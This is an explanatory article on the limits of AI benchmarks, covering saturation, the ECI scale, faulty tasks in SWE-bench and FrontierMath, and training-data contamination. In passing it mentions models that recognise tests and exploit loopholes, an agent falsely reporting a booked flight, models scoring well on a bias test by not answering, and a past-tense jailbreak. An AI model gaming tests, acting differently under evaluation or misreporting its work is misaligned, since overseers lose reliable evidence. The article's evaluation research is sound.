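# Why existing AI benchmarks are considered insufficient for testing frontier models and their effects on society

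## What benchmarks are for and what their critics say

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers run many models on the same tasks to compare their scores. The tasks might be multiple-choice chemistry questions, bugs in real software that the model has to fix, or conversations with a simulated airline customer. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them too.

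Over the past few years, many researchers have argued that benchmarks are no longer adequate for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre, covers about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject is the shortcomings of benchmarks. More than half appeared in 2023 or later. The reviewers started from one critical paper and followed citations outward, leaving out papers that only introduce or apply a benchmark. Their collection is therefore a good guide to the range of complaints, but not to how many benchmarks have a given flaw.

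### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark has four parts: a task set, a harness, a scorer and a summary score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, gives an example task in which a model has to fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty.

The **task** consists of the faulty code, the instructions and the criteria for success. A benchmark contains many such tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from problems that programmers reported in popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

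A language model only produces text, so it cannot open the file with the bug by itself. The **harness** is the software around the model that lets it do so. It passes the instructions to the model, gives it tools to read files, edit them and run tests, returns the results, and stops the attempt when the model reaches a limit on time or tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Anthropic distinguishes the software that lets the model act from the software that runs the tasks and records what happened, but "harness" here covers both. The score measures the model and the harness together, so the same model may score differently with a different harness.

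The **scorer** then decides whether the repair counts. In the login example, two small programs check that the system now rejects an empty password and a missing one. A stricter scorer could add a second model that grades the code's quality against written criteria, or a check that the security log recorded the blocked attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that worked before. Good scorers check the result itself rather than the model's account of it, because an agent (a model that acts through tools) may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

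Finally, the tester has to combine these verdicts into a **summary score**, and there is more than one legitimate way to do it because models give different answers on different attempts. Suppose a model fixes the login bug with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which Anthropic calls pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that all *k* succeed, pass^k, is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.75 and three attempts, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%. So the same model can score 42%, 75% or 98% on the same bug, depending on what the tester chooses to measure. The 98% matters to a programmer who can try three proposed fixes and keep the one that works, while the 42% matters to a company whose customers expect the right answer every time.

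A summary score can also be accurate but useless. Anthropic's *Evaluating AI systems* describes how the company ran BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, and found that some of its models had a bias score of zero because they weren't answering the questions. The score had looked like progress until a colleague who had helped build BBQ asked whether the models were answering at all.

### Four uses of a score

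People use benchmark scores to rank models, track progress over time, argue that a model is not dangerous, and inform laws and purchases. These uses require different things of a test.

Ranking models is in one respect the least demanding use of benchmarks, because only the order has to be right. If a faulty scorer rejects the same share of correct answers from every model, all the scores are too low, but the best model still comes first. Ranking does require equal treatment, though, and the commercial stakes work against that. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, two organisations that test models after release, run some of the public benchmarks themselves, but their results are not the most cited, according to the forum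 post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*.

To track progress, a test has to stay informative for years. According to Anthropic, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to more than 80% in a single year, which leaves little room to measure later gains. One alternative is to compare models with people instead of reporting a percentage score. Researchers establish a human baseline by timing skilled people on each task, then estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability. In late 2025 the best systems had a time horizon in software work of just over two hours at 50% reliability and about 25 minutes at 80%. The two figures differ only because of the reliability required, and newer models have since gone well past both.

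Benchmarks are much harder to use for safety decisions. Several developers have published frameworks in which they promise extra safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, and some tie that level to benchmarks. xAI bases its thresholds on scores on public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. Magic, a smaller company, uses benchmark scores to decide when it must start fuller tests and protective measures. These decisions depend on a model's absolute score rather than its rank, and a failure has to mean that the model *cannot* do the task. That depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, because a different prompt can turn a failure into a success. The task must also be solvable. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is usually broken. A broken task is a bigger problem in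 a safety argument than for a product team, because the failures look like evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

Lawmakers and buyers instead need to predict how a model will behave in a particular setting. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale whenever a new model comes out. Anthropic says that teams with their own tests can switch to a better model within days, while teams without them face weeks of checking. Teams build these tests from their own failures and their users' requests, and a public ranking is a poor substitute.

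Whether a benchmark is insufficient depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Anthropic recommends that developers continuously run old tests on which their product scores close to 100%, because any drop is a sign that something has broken. But such high scores make these tests useless for choosing between the best models.

### Anthropic's call for better tests

The AI developer Anthropic made one of the clearest early statements of the complaint on 1 July 2024, when it offered to fund outside organisations to build new evaluations. "Evaluation" is a broader term than "benchmark" and also covers experiments with people and open-ended probing by experts. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding to build valuation tools for AI model safety* quotes the company as saying that "the current evaluations landscape is limited". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation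 of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024) reports that Anthropic also said good safety-relevant evaluations were hard to develop and "the demand is outpacing the supply".

The company asked for proposals in three groups.

| Group | What Anthropic wanted |
|---|---|
| Safety-level assessments | Tests of cyber operations, of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, of autonomy, of social manipulation and other national security risks, and of misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) |
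| Advanced capability and safety metrics | Tests of advanced science, of harmful outputs and refusals, of performance in many languages, and of societal impacts |
| Infrastructure, tools and methods | Software that lets subject experts build tests without writing code, and networks for large trials with human participants |

Several of these requests called for more than a list of questions with an answer key. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could assist with cyber operations, or carry them out alone, at the level of sophisticated attackers. AINews' *Anthropic's New Initiative for Developing AI Model Evaluations* mentions discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits as critical parts of that. The weapons tests were to cover both novices who could not otherwise build a weapon and experts who might build a deadlier one. The request on autonomy included a model's ability to acquire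 money and computing power. Refusals were difficult to test because they need to be selective. A model that refuses every question about chemistry is harmless but useless to a chemist, so a test has to separate truly dangerous answers from information with ordinary uses. Anthropic also hoped to run regular uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without AI help, with thousands of participants.

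There were reasons to be suspicious of Anthropic's offer to fund new tests. SiliconANGLE pointed out that any AI company benefits commercially from tests that make its own models look better. Anthropic also wanted the tests to fit its own safety levels, the tiers of risk and required safeguards in its internal policy, so researchers who took the money might have to accept a definition of safety they did not share. The Stack found it unclear how the company would share the results with the rest of the industry, although the application page told test builders that they could distribute or sell their work. These objections concern who should fund and design the tests. They do little to weaken the case that existing benchmarks are insufficient, which many people with no commercial interest had also made.

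Safety benchmarks were multiplying at the time, however. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey by Röttger and colleagues in which about 46% of the relevant safety benchmarks dated from 2023, and 15 more datasets appeared in the first two months of 2024. Any shortage in July 2024 was in the supply of tests that measured the right things well enough to act on.

### The evaluation gap

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. The report was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, reports an emerging consensus across jurisdictions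 that this gap needs to be closed promptly.

Bengio and colleagues find that tests often overstate how useful a system is, because real tasks are messier than test tasks. They also warn that tests may understate danger. Models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. Because tests can err in either direction, applying a standard discount to all the scores would not correct them.

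Bengio and colleagues give several different reasons for the gap. Many common tests are outdated or cover a narrow set of tasks. Others are contaminated, meaning that test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, and most developers neither track nor disclose this. The criticism can be sorted into three claims, which can be true or false independently and require different evidence.

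One criticism of benchmarks is that they become saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the ceiling that the results can no longer be used to rank them or track progress. By late 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and above 80% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is the easiest criticism to check, since the scores themselves are the evidence, and the most obvious remedy is to write harder questions.

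**Some tests don't exist, and others measure the wrong thing.** Sometimes nobody has built a test, as with much of Anthropic's list in 2024; even in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found major gaps in the evidence on how AI use affects people's autonomy. Other tests measure something different from what their names suggest. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model may find the right option in a multiple-choice test through a shortcut, without the reasoning that the question was meant to require. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. If so, a developer could report a "safer" model after merely building a more capable one. Checking for such problems requires comparing the test's content with the conclusion people draw from it, and making the questions harder doesn't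 fix them.

**Results do not carry over to use.** A test may accurately measure a real ability and still predict little about what happens once people use the model, a problem known as a lack of external validity. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models trained to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. In a medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Users also phrase requests in ways that testers did not anticipate, and researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Evidence on this third claim has to come from observing models in use,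 but outside researchers have only limited access to records of those interactions.

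## How benchmarks stop telling the best models apart

A benchmark can still distinguish between models that all score highly. If five models score 99%, 97%, 95%, 92% and 90% on ten thousand questions, the gaps are large enough to rank them with great confidence. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) therefore calls a benchmark saturated only when the top models' scores are both near its ceiling and so close together that chance could explain the differences.

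When only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. The best models have similar scores well below the maximum, perhaps because they all lack the same skill, or because the test is too noisy to detect real differences between them. In slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) say a stagnant test can become useful again after a breakthrough in how models work, and give the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example. The best score on those puzzles has risen from 18% to 98.5%, according to Globaia, a website that charts trends in AI.

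A benchmark can still tell the best models apart after they reach human level. If people average 70% on a test and the best model gets 71%, there are still 29 points left to gain, and several models above 70% may be easy to tell apart. Many benchmarks also have no reliable human baseline, so it is impractical to use human performance to define when a benchmark stops distinguishing between models. People often treat the two ideas as the same. On the web page for a newer exam, *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, Scale AI says MMLU and GPQA are no longer strong signals of progress because frontier models "reach or exceed human level performance on them".

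### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues also propose rating a benchmark's saturation between 0 and 1. They compare the score gap between the first and fifth models on its leaderboard with the gap that chance might produce.

Scores depend partly on chance, because a test contains a limited sample of questions and a different sample would have given slightly different scores. For a model that answers a share *s* of *n* questions correctly, the usual estimate of this error is the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*. Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with an "effective" size, the square root of *n*. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full *n*, the largest would have errors so small that they would hardly ever count as saturated.

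The calculation then has three steps, where *s*₁ is the top score and *s*₅ the fifth:

SE = √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *n*^0.5 )

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, *R* is the gap measured in standard errors, and *S* is the index. If the first and fifth models have the same score, *S* is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an index of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call an index from 0.01 up to 0.3 low, from 0.7 up to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or more very high.

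On a 500-question test, the best model might score 95% and the fifth-best 93%. The formula uses the square root of 500, about 22, as the number of questions, which gives a standard error of about 7.1 percentage points. The gap between the models is only 2 points, so *R* is 0.28 and *S* is about 0.92, which is very high saturation. Changing only the exponent on *n*, so that the formula uses all 500 questions, cuts the standard error to 1.5 points, raises *R* to 1.33, and lowers *S* to about 0.17, which is low saturation.

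Akhtar and colleagues defend an exponent of 0.5 as a balance between letting the size of a test dominate the result and ignoring size altogether. They also tried exponents of 0 and 1. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated stayed much the same, with rank correlations of about 0.9, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label when the exponent went from 0.5 to 1. Most of the rest moved to a neighbouring label, though the 500-question example falls from very high to low. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but a poor guide to how many benchmarks are saturated.

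The label "low" can also mislead. In the example, saturation counts as low, yet the first and fifth models' scores are only 1.33 standard errors apart, even with all 500 questions. Statisticians usually want a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors before they call two scores different. By that standard the two models are statistically tied, as they are whenever the index is above about 0.02.

The formula also simplifies in the opposite direction, by treating the two models as if they had answered separate sets of questions when they answered the same ones. In the example, the best model makes 25 mistakes and the fifth makes 35. If the fifth model missed the same 25 questions and ten more, the best model is right on all ten questions where the two differ, which luck would rarely produce. If they have no mistakes in common, the best model is right on 35 of the 60 questions where they differ,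 which could easily be luck. Readers can't tell which of these happened from a leaderboard that publishes only total scores.

The index leaves out the second half of the definition because Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. If the top and fifth scores on the 500-question test were 3% and 2%, *S* would be about 0.96, higher than for 95% and 93%, even though the models had barely begun to solve the test. They acknowledge that bunching at low scores is better described as stagnation, and that the available data often make it hard to tell stagnation from saturation.

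### Which benchmarks saturate

To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues collected the 190 benchmarks named in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others from highly cited papers and to fill gaps such as multilingual tests, for a total of 60. Of these, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, including 14 that reached 0.9. That is nearly half, but the figure applies to prominent text benchmarks and would change if the index used a different exponent.

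Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% were at 0.7 or above, compared with 42.9% of those released within the past two years. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included other properties of the benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed target, although they say they can't determine the cause from their data. The 42.9% figure may be the more worrying one, since it means that many benchmarks were already becoming less able to rank the best models within two years of release.

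The other consistent predictor was size, with larger tests having lower indices. This is partly a result of the formula, which includes the square root of *n*. A test with 16 times as many questions has half the standard error, so it gets a lower index even if the models' scores are identical. More questions do allow finer measurement, but the finding is weaker evidence than it seems that large tests will last longer.

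Akhtar and colleagues found similar levels of saturation in public and private benchmarks and concluded that hiding the questions does not appear to prevent it. Many test builders keep their questions private so that developers can't train on them. In their slides, Akhtar and Reuel make the claim more strongly, listing the protective effect of private tests among the myths that the study had busted.

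However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy halved the risk of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so the study could easily have missed an effect of that size. There is still good reason to expect only limited protection from secrecy. It can stop a model from memorising the answers, but as models get better at the task, they will saturate a private test as readily as a public one.

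Other apparent safeguards against saturation also looked weaker once the researchers considered the benchmarks' age. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months old compared with 49. Tests that required written answers did no better than multiple-choice tests of similar age. Tests curated by experts held up better at comparable ages. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as one that remained unsaturated despite long exposure, but the best score on its first version has since reached 98.5%.

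### How fast recent tests filled up

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built Humanity's Last Exam as a harder successor to saturated tests such as MMLU. For its preview version, nearly 1,000 contributors competing for a $500,000 prize pool wrote 2,700 questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Scale AI lowers a model's rank only if another model's whole confidence interval lies above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank.

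Frontier models did badly at first, scoring 3% at launch according to Globaia. By December 2025, the best score that developers had reported was 41.0%, from a version of Google's Gemini 3 (Buntz, 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*). In June 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*). That single run cost about $2,200, so harder exams are also expensive to give.

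The figures from November 2026 are higher still, but they come from a different kind of test, in which the models could use tools. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.2% for the company's new model and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with two other Anthropic models in between. Because of the tools, the jump from 53% to 74% can't be read as five months of progress. The 17-point spread suggests that the exam can still separate strong models, at least when they can use tools.

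Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 approached the maximum faster, with the best models going from under a third of the problems solved to nearly all of them in less than a year. The tier is Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, and each one took a professor or postdoctoral researcher several weeks to write, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record at 19% until OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September OpenAI announced a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The earlier and later scores are not strictly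 comparable, because Epoch had corrected or removed faulty problems in the meantime, leaving 43.

OpenAI says on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" Tier 4, but Akhtar and colleagues' index, *S*, puts the test's saturation at a low level. OpenAI's own comparison, as reproduced by the software company Vellum, gives Astra 97.6%, two versions of Claude Fable 87.8% each, and Claude Opus 5 73.2%. Adding GPT-5.5 at about 75% makes five models, and with 73.2% as the fifth score, *S* is a little under 0.2. OpenAI means that its model has solved almost all the problems, while Akhtar and colleagues mean that the leading models have become indistinguishable. In September 2026, Tier 4 could still rank Astra above its rivals, but it had almost no room left to show that a later model was better than Astra.

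Scores on the ARC-AGI tests have risen at a similar speed. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, Buntz lists developer-reported scores of 31.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in mid-November 2025, and 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that let it keep its reasoning between moves and 62.7% with the standard one, so how much room the test left for improvement depended on the harness.

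Test builders can still find tasks that models do badly. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, and reported that models did poorly on it. But the history of Tier 4 is a reason to doubt that a low score at launch will last.

### When saturation means success

Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as neutral. If a test is valid and covers the task properly, top scores near the ceiling may mean that the models have mastered the task.

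The best models may already perform about equally well on much everyday work. In the review *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, though it is worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one reviewer's impression, but if it is right, a test of ordinary tasks that gave both models the same score would be accurate.

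The reply depends on the test being a good sample of the task, and it establishes mastery only of what the test contains. Scale AI said in advance that high accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions, but would not by itself suggest an ability to do research independently. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind ARC-AGI, was similarly cautious after Astra's result. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, it pointed out that its closed, predictable puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

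Small differences near the maximum score can still matter. In the 500-question example, the best model made 25 mistakes and the fifth made 35, so the fifth was wrong 40% more often even though its score was only two points lower. If each mistake costs money, a buyer would want to know whether that difference is real, but a 500-question test is too small to establish that.

### Joining many tests on one scale

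Another reply is that no single benchmark has to last, because researchers can move to a harder one as models outgrow it, provided they have some way of connecting the two tests.

Combining the current tests into a total doesn't provide that connection. Artificial Analysis publishes an overall "Intelligence Index", which combined ten tests in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that by July the index combined nine tests and the same model scored 60. Comparing a model's July score with a June score would make the model look worse than it was.

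Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, both on the same scale, and predicts the model's score from the difference:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope, *α*, which describes how quickly scores rise with ability. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

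The resulting curve is S-shaped, so the best models' scores bunch together near the top. With *α* set to 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit above it scores 73%, a difference of 23 points. A model three units above the difficulty scores 95% and one four units above scores 98%, so the same one-unit difference in ability adds only 3 points. On a harder benchmark, those two models would fall on the steep middle of the curve, and their scores would be clearly different.

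Researchers can compare benchmarks through models that have taken more than one of them. Suppose an old model took an easy test and a medium one, while a new model took the medium test and a hard one. The medium test allows a comparison of the two models, and through them a comparison of the easy and hard tests. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, then used a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores.

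The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to choose both. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, to 0. For the published ECI, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model that scores 150 is not "15% better" than one that scores 130.

To check that the scale measures something real, Ho and colleagues compared it with time horizons. Using a random 60% of the models that had both measurements, they fitted a line from estimated ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested it on the other 40%. Estimated ability explained 85% of the variation (an *R*² of 0.85), compared with 0.75 for GPQA scores alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. A few single benchmarks did better than the combined scale, but each had at most 13 models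 to compare. This is decent evidence that the combined scale measures more than the quirks of any one test, though time horizons are themselves test results.

A scale like this allows comparisons that no single benchmark in this section could support, because each benchmark was too hard for the early models or too easy for the late ones. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, while the best models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI has also used the index to estimate that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months.

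The index can also detect changes of pace, but it risks false alarms. Epoch AI reports that the best score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. But when Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate. Globaia reports that METR, the independent evaluator behind the time-horizon measurements, later applied Anthropic's version of the index to Anthropic's own models and found a rise of about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since.

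The ECI is much less good at ranking the leaders, which is the problem that saturation created in the first place. In summer 2026 Epoch AI's table had these four models near the top:

| Model | ECI score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

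The whole group lies within a point and a half, while each interval is about six points wide. Epoch also refits the index as new results come in, which can move a model's score by more than the gap between it and its rivals. Epoch gave Opus 5 a score of 159 when it came out in July, according to The Decoder, but the same model has 161.6 in the later table. Noise of this size can't easily explain larger gaps, such as the one in November 2026, when Globaia put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, more than eleven points above the summer's best score.

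A single number also hides what each model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A separate analysis they cite found two main patterns in benchmark scores. One was roughly general ability, and the other, which the analyst called "Claudiness", was strong coding combined with weaker vision and mathematics. A company that wants a model to read X-rays would learn little from a ranking in which strong coding can make up for poor vision.

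The choice of benchmarks matters too, because the method uses average scores rather than answers to individual questions. If someone split one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty, its results would count twice without adding any information. On the newest and hardest benchmarks, almost every model scores near zero. This is the flat part of the curve, and scores there give little information about how hard a benchmark is. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high.

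The joined scale depends above all on the scores that go into it. Ho and colleagues note that it inherits limitations from the underlying benchmarks, including error-ridden questions, unrealistic tasks and scores that vary with the test setup. Epoch produced some of the scores itself using a consistent setup, but others came from outside sources that often used different harnesses for different models. Combining many benchmarks can average out errors that differ from one to the next, but not errors that they share.

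## Faulty questions, leaked answers and the effect of the test setup

Even when the best models still have plenty of room to improve on a benchmark, their scores can be wrong. The tests may reject correct answers, or a model may have been trained on the answers. A developer may publish only the best of many results, and the harness, the software that runs the model on the test, may not provide something the model needs. Some of these errors raise scores and others lower them, so errors in the same test can hide one another.

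### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to remove bad questions from SWE-bench, a benchmark published in 2023. Some of the original tasks were impossible to solve as written. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified again. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

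The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required details the instructions never mentioned. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests require a new function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. One description covers a single bug, but the tests check for three repairs because the programmer who originally fixed that bug repaired two others at the same time.

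The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI only audited tasks that o3, a strong model, had trouble with. Tests that reject correct answers should be more common among those tasks than among the other 362. The audit was also likely to miss tests so lax that they accept an incomplete repair, because o3 would have passed those tasks regularly.

Faulty tasks put a ceiling on the score. If a share *f* of the tasks rejects every correct answer, a model that solves all the others scores 1 − *f*. On SWE-bench Verified, *f* is at least 82/500, or 16.4%, so no model can score above 83.6%. The best model's 80.9% was less than 3 points from that maximum, which means it had solved about 97% of the sound tasks. Faulty tasks also shrink the differences between models. Two models that are 10 points apart on the sound tasks would be only 8.4 points apart on the full set. Their order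 stays the same, but someone tracking progress would conclude that coding models had almost stopped improving, when in fact few tasks were left that they could still pass.

The same arithmetic gives these ceilings for the benchmarks that OpenAI and Epoch AI audited in 2026:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faulty tasks found | Ceiling if no model can pass them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 82 | 83.6% |
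| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 200 to 249 | 65.9% to 72.6% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, first version | 300 | 128 | 57.3% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, first version | 50 | 19 | 62.0% |

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter checked the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 of them broken. Five software engineers separately reviewed each of the 286, and this review put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, but the true share could be higher because nobody in this audit reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter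 had passed.

With 30% of the tasks broken, the highest possible score should be about 70%, yet the best model had scored 80.3%. Models can evidently pass some broken tasks. Some of these had lax tests, which raise scores. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Counting only the other faults, 23% to 25% of the tasks are broken and the highest possible score is 75% to 77%, which is still below the best model's score. Some models must therefore have passed tests whose requirements were missing from the instructions or contradicted them. They may have guessed those requirements or already known them.

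OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in how people measure them, but an independent audit also found these faults. The audit, described in the forum thread *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, covered the whole set and found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. That is close to OpenAI's figure once the lax tests are left out.

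Questions written from scratch by experts can be just as unreliable. Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems and other mathematicians reviewed them. After a second review of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers checked the flags, and Epoch released a corrected version in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338.

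The rise from 5% to 42% suggests that the first reviewers missed most of the errors. Few people can check a problem that takes a specialist days to solve, and the models that can now help with the checking did not exist when Epoch wrote the problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected set while the rankings stayed broadly the same, as one would expect if the errors had lowered every model's score to a similar degree.

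### Leaked answers

Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. A model trained on a test question and its solution may do better on it than on an equally hard new question, even if it can't reproduce the answer. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable to contamination because its bugs and their fixes are in public code that many developers use for training.

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that it had identified as almost impossible. One task's tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this setting had been added to the software in about version 4.1. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months. Some of the 31 successes may have been good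 guesses, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much contamination could affect scores.

OpenAI then checked systematically for contamination by using GPT-5 to prompt another model for memorized details of each task. GPT-5 received the task description, the official fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out those details, adjusting its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained, from none to strong. Because GPT-5 had been given the answer and might leak it, OpenAI had a second judge check the strong cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

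The three models examined (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) each reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the problem and its fix, including the line numbers.

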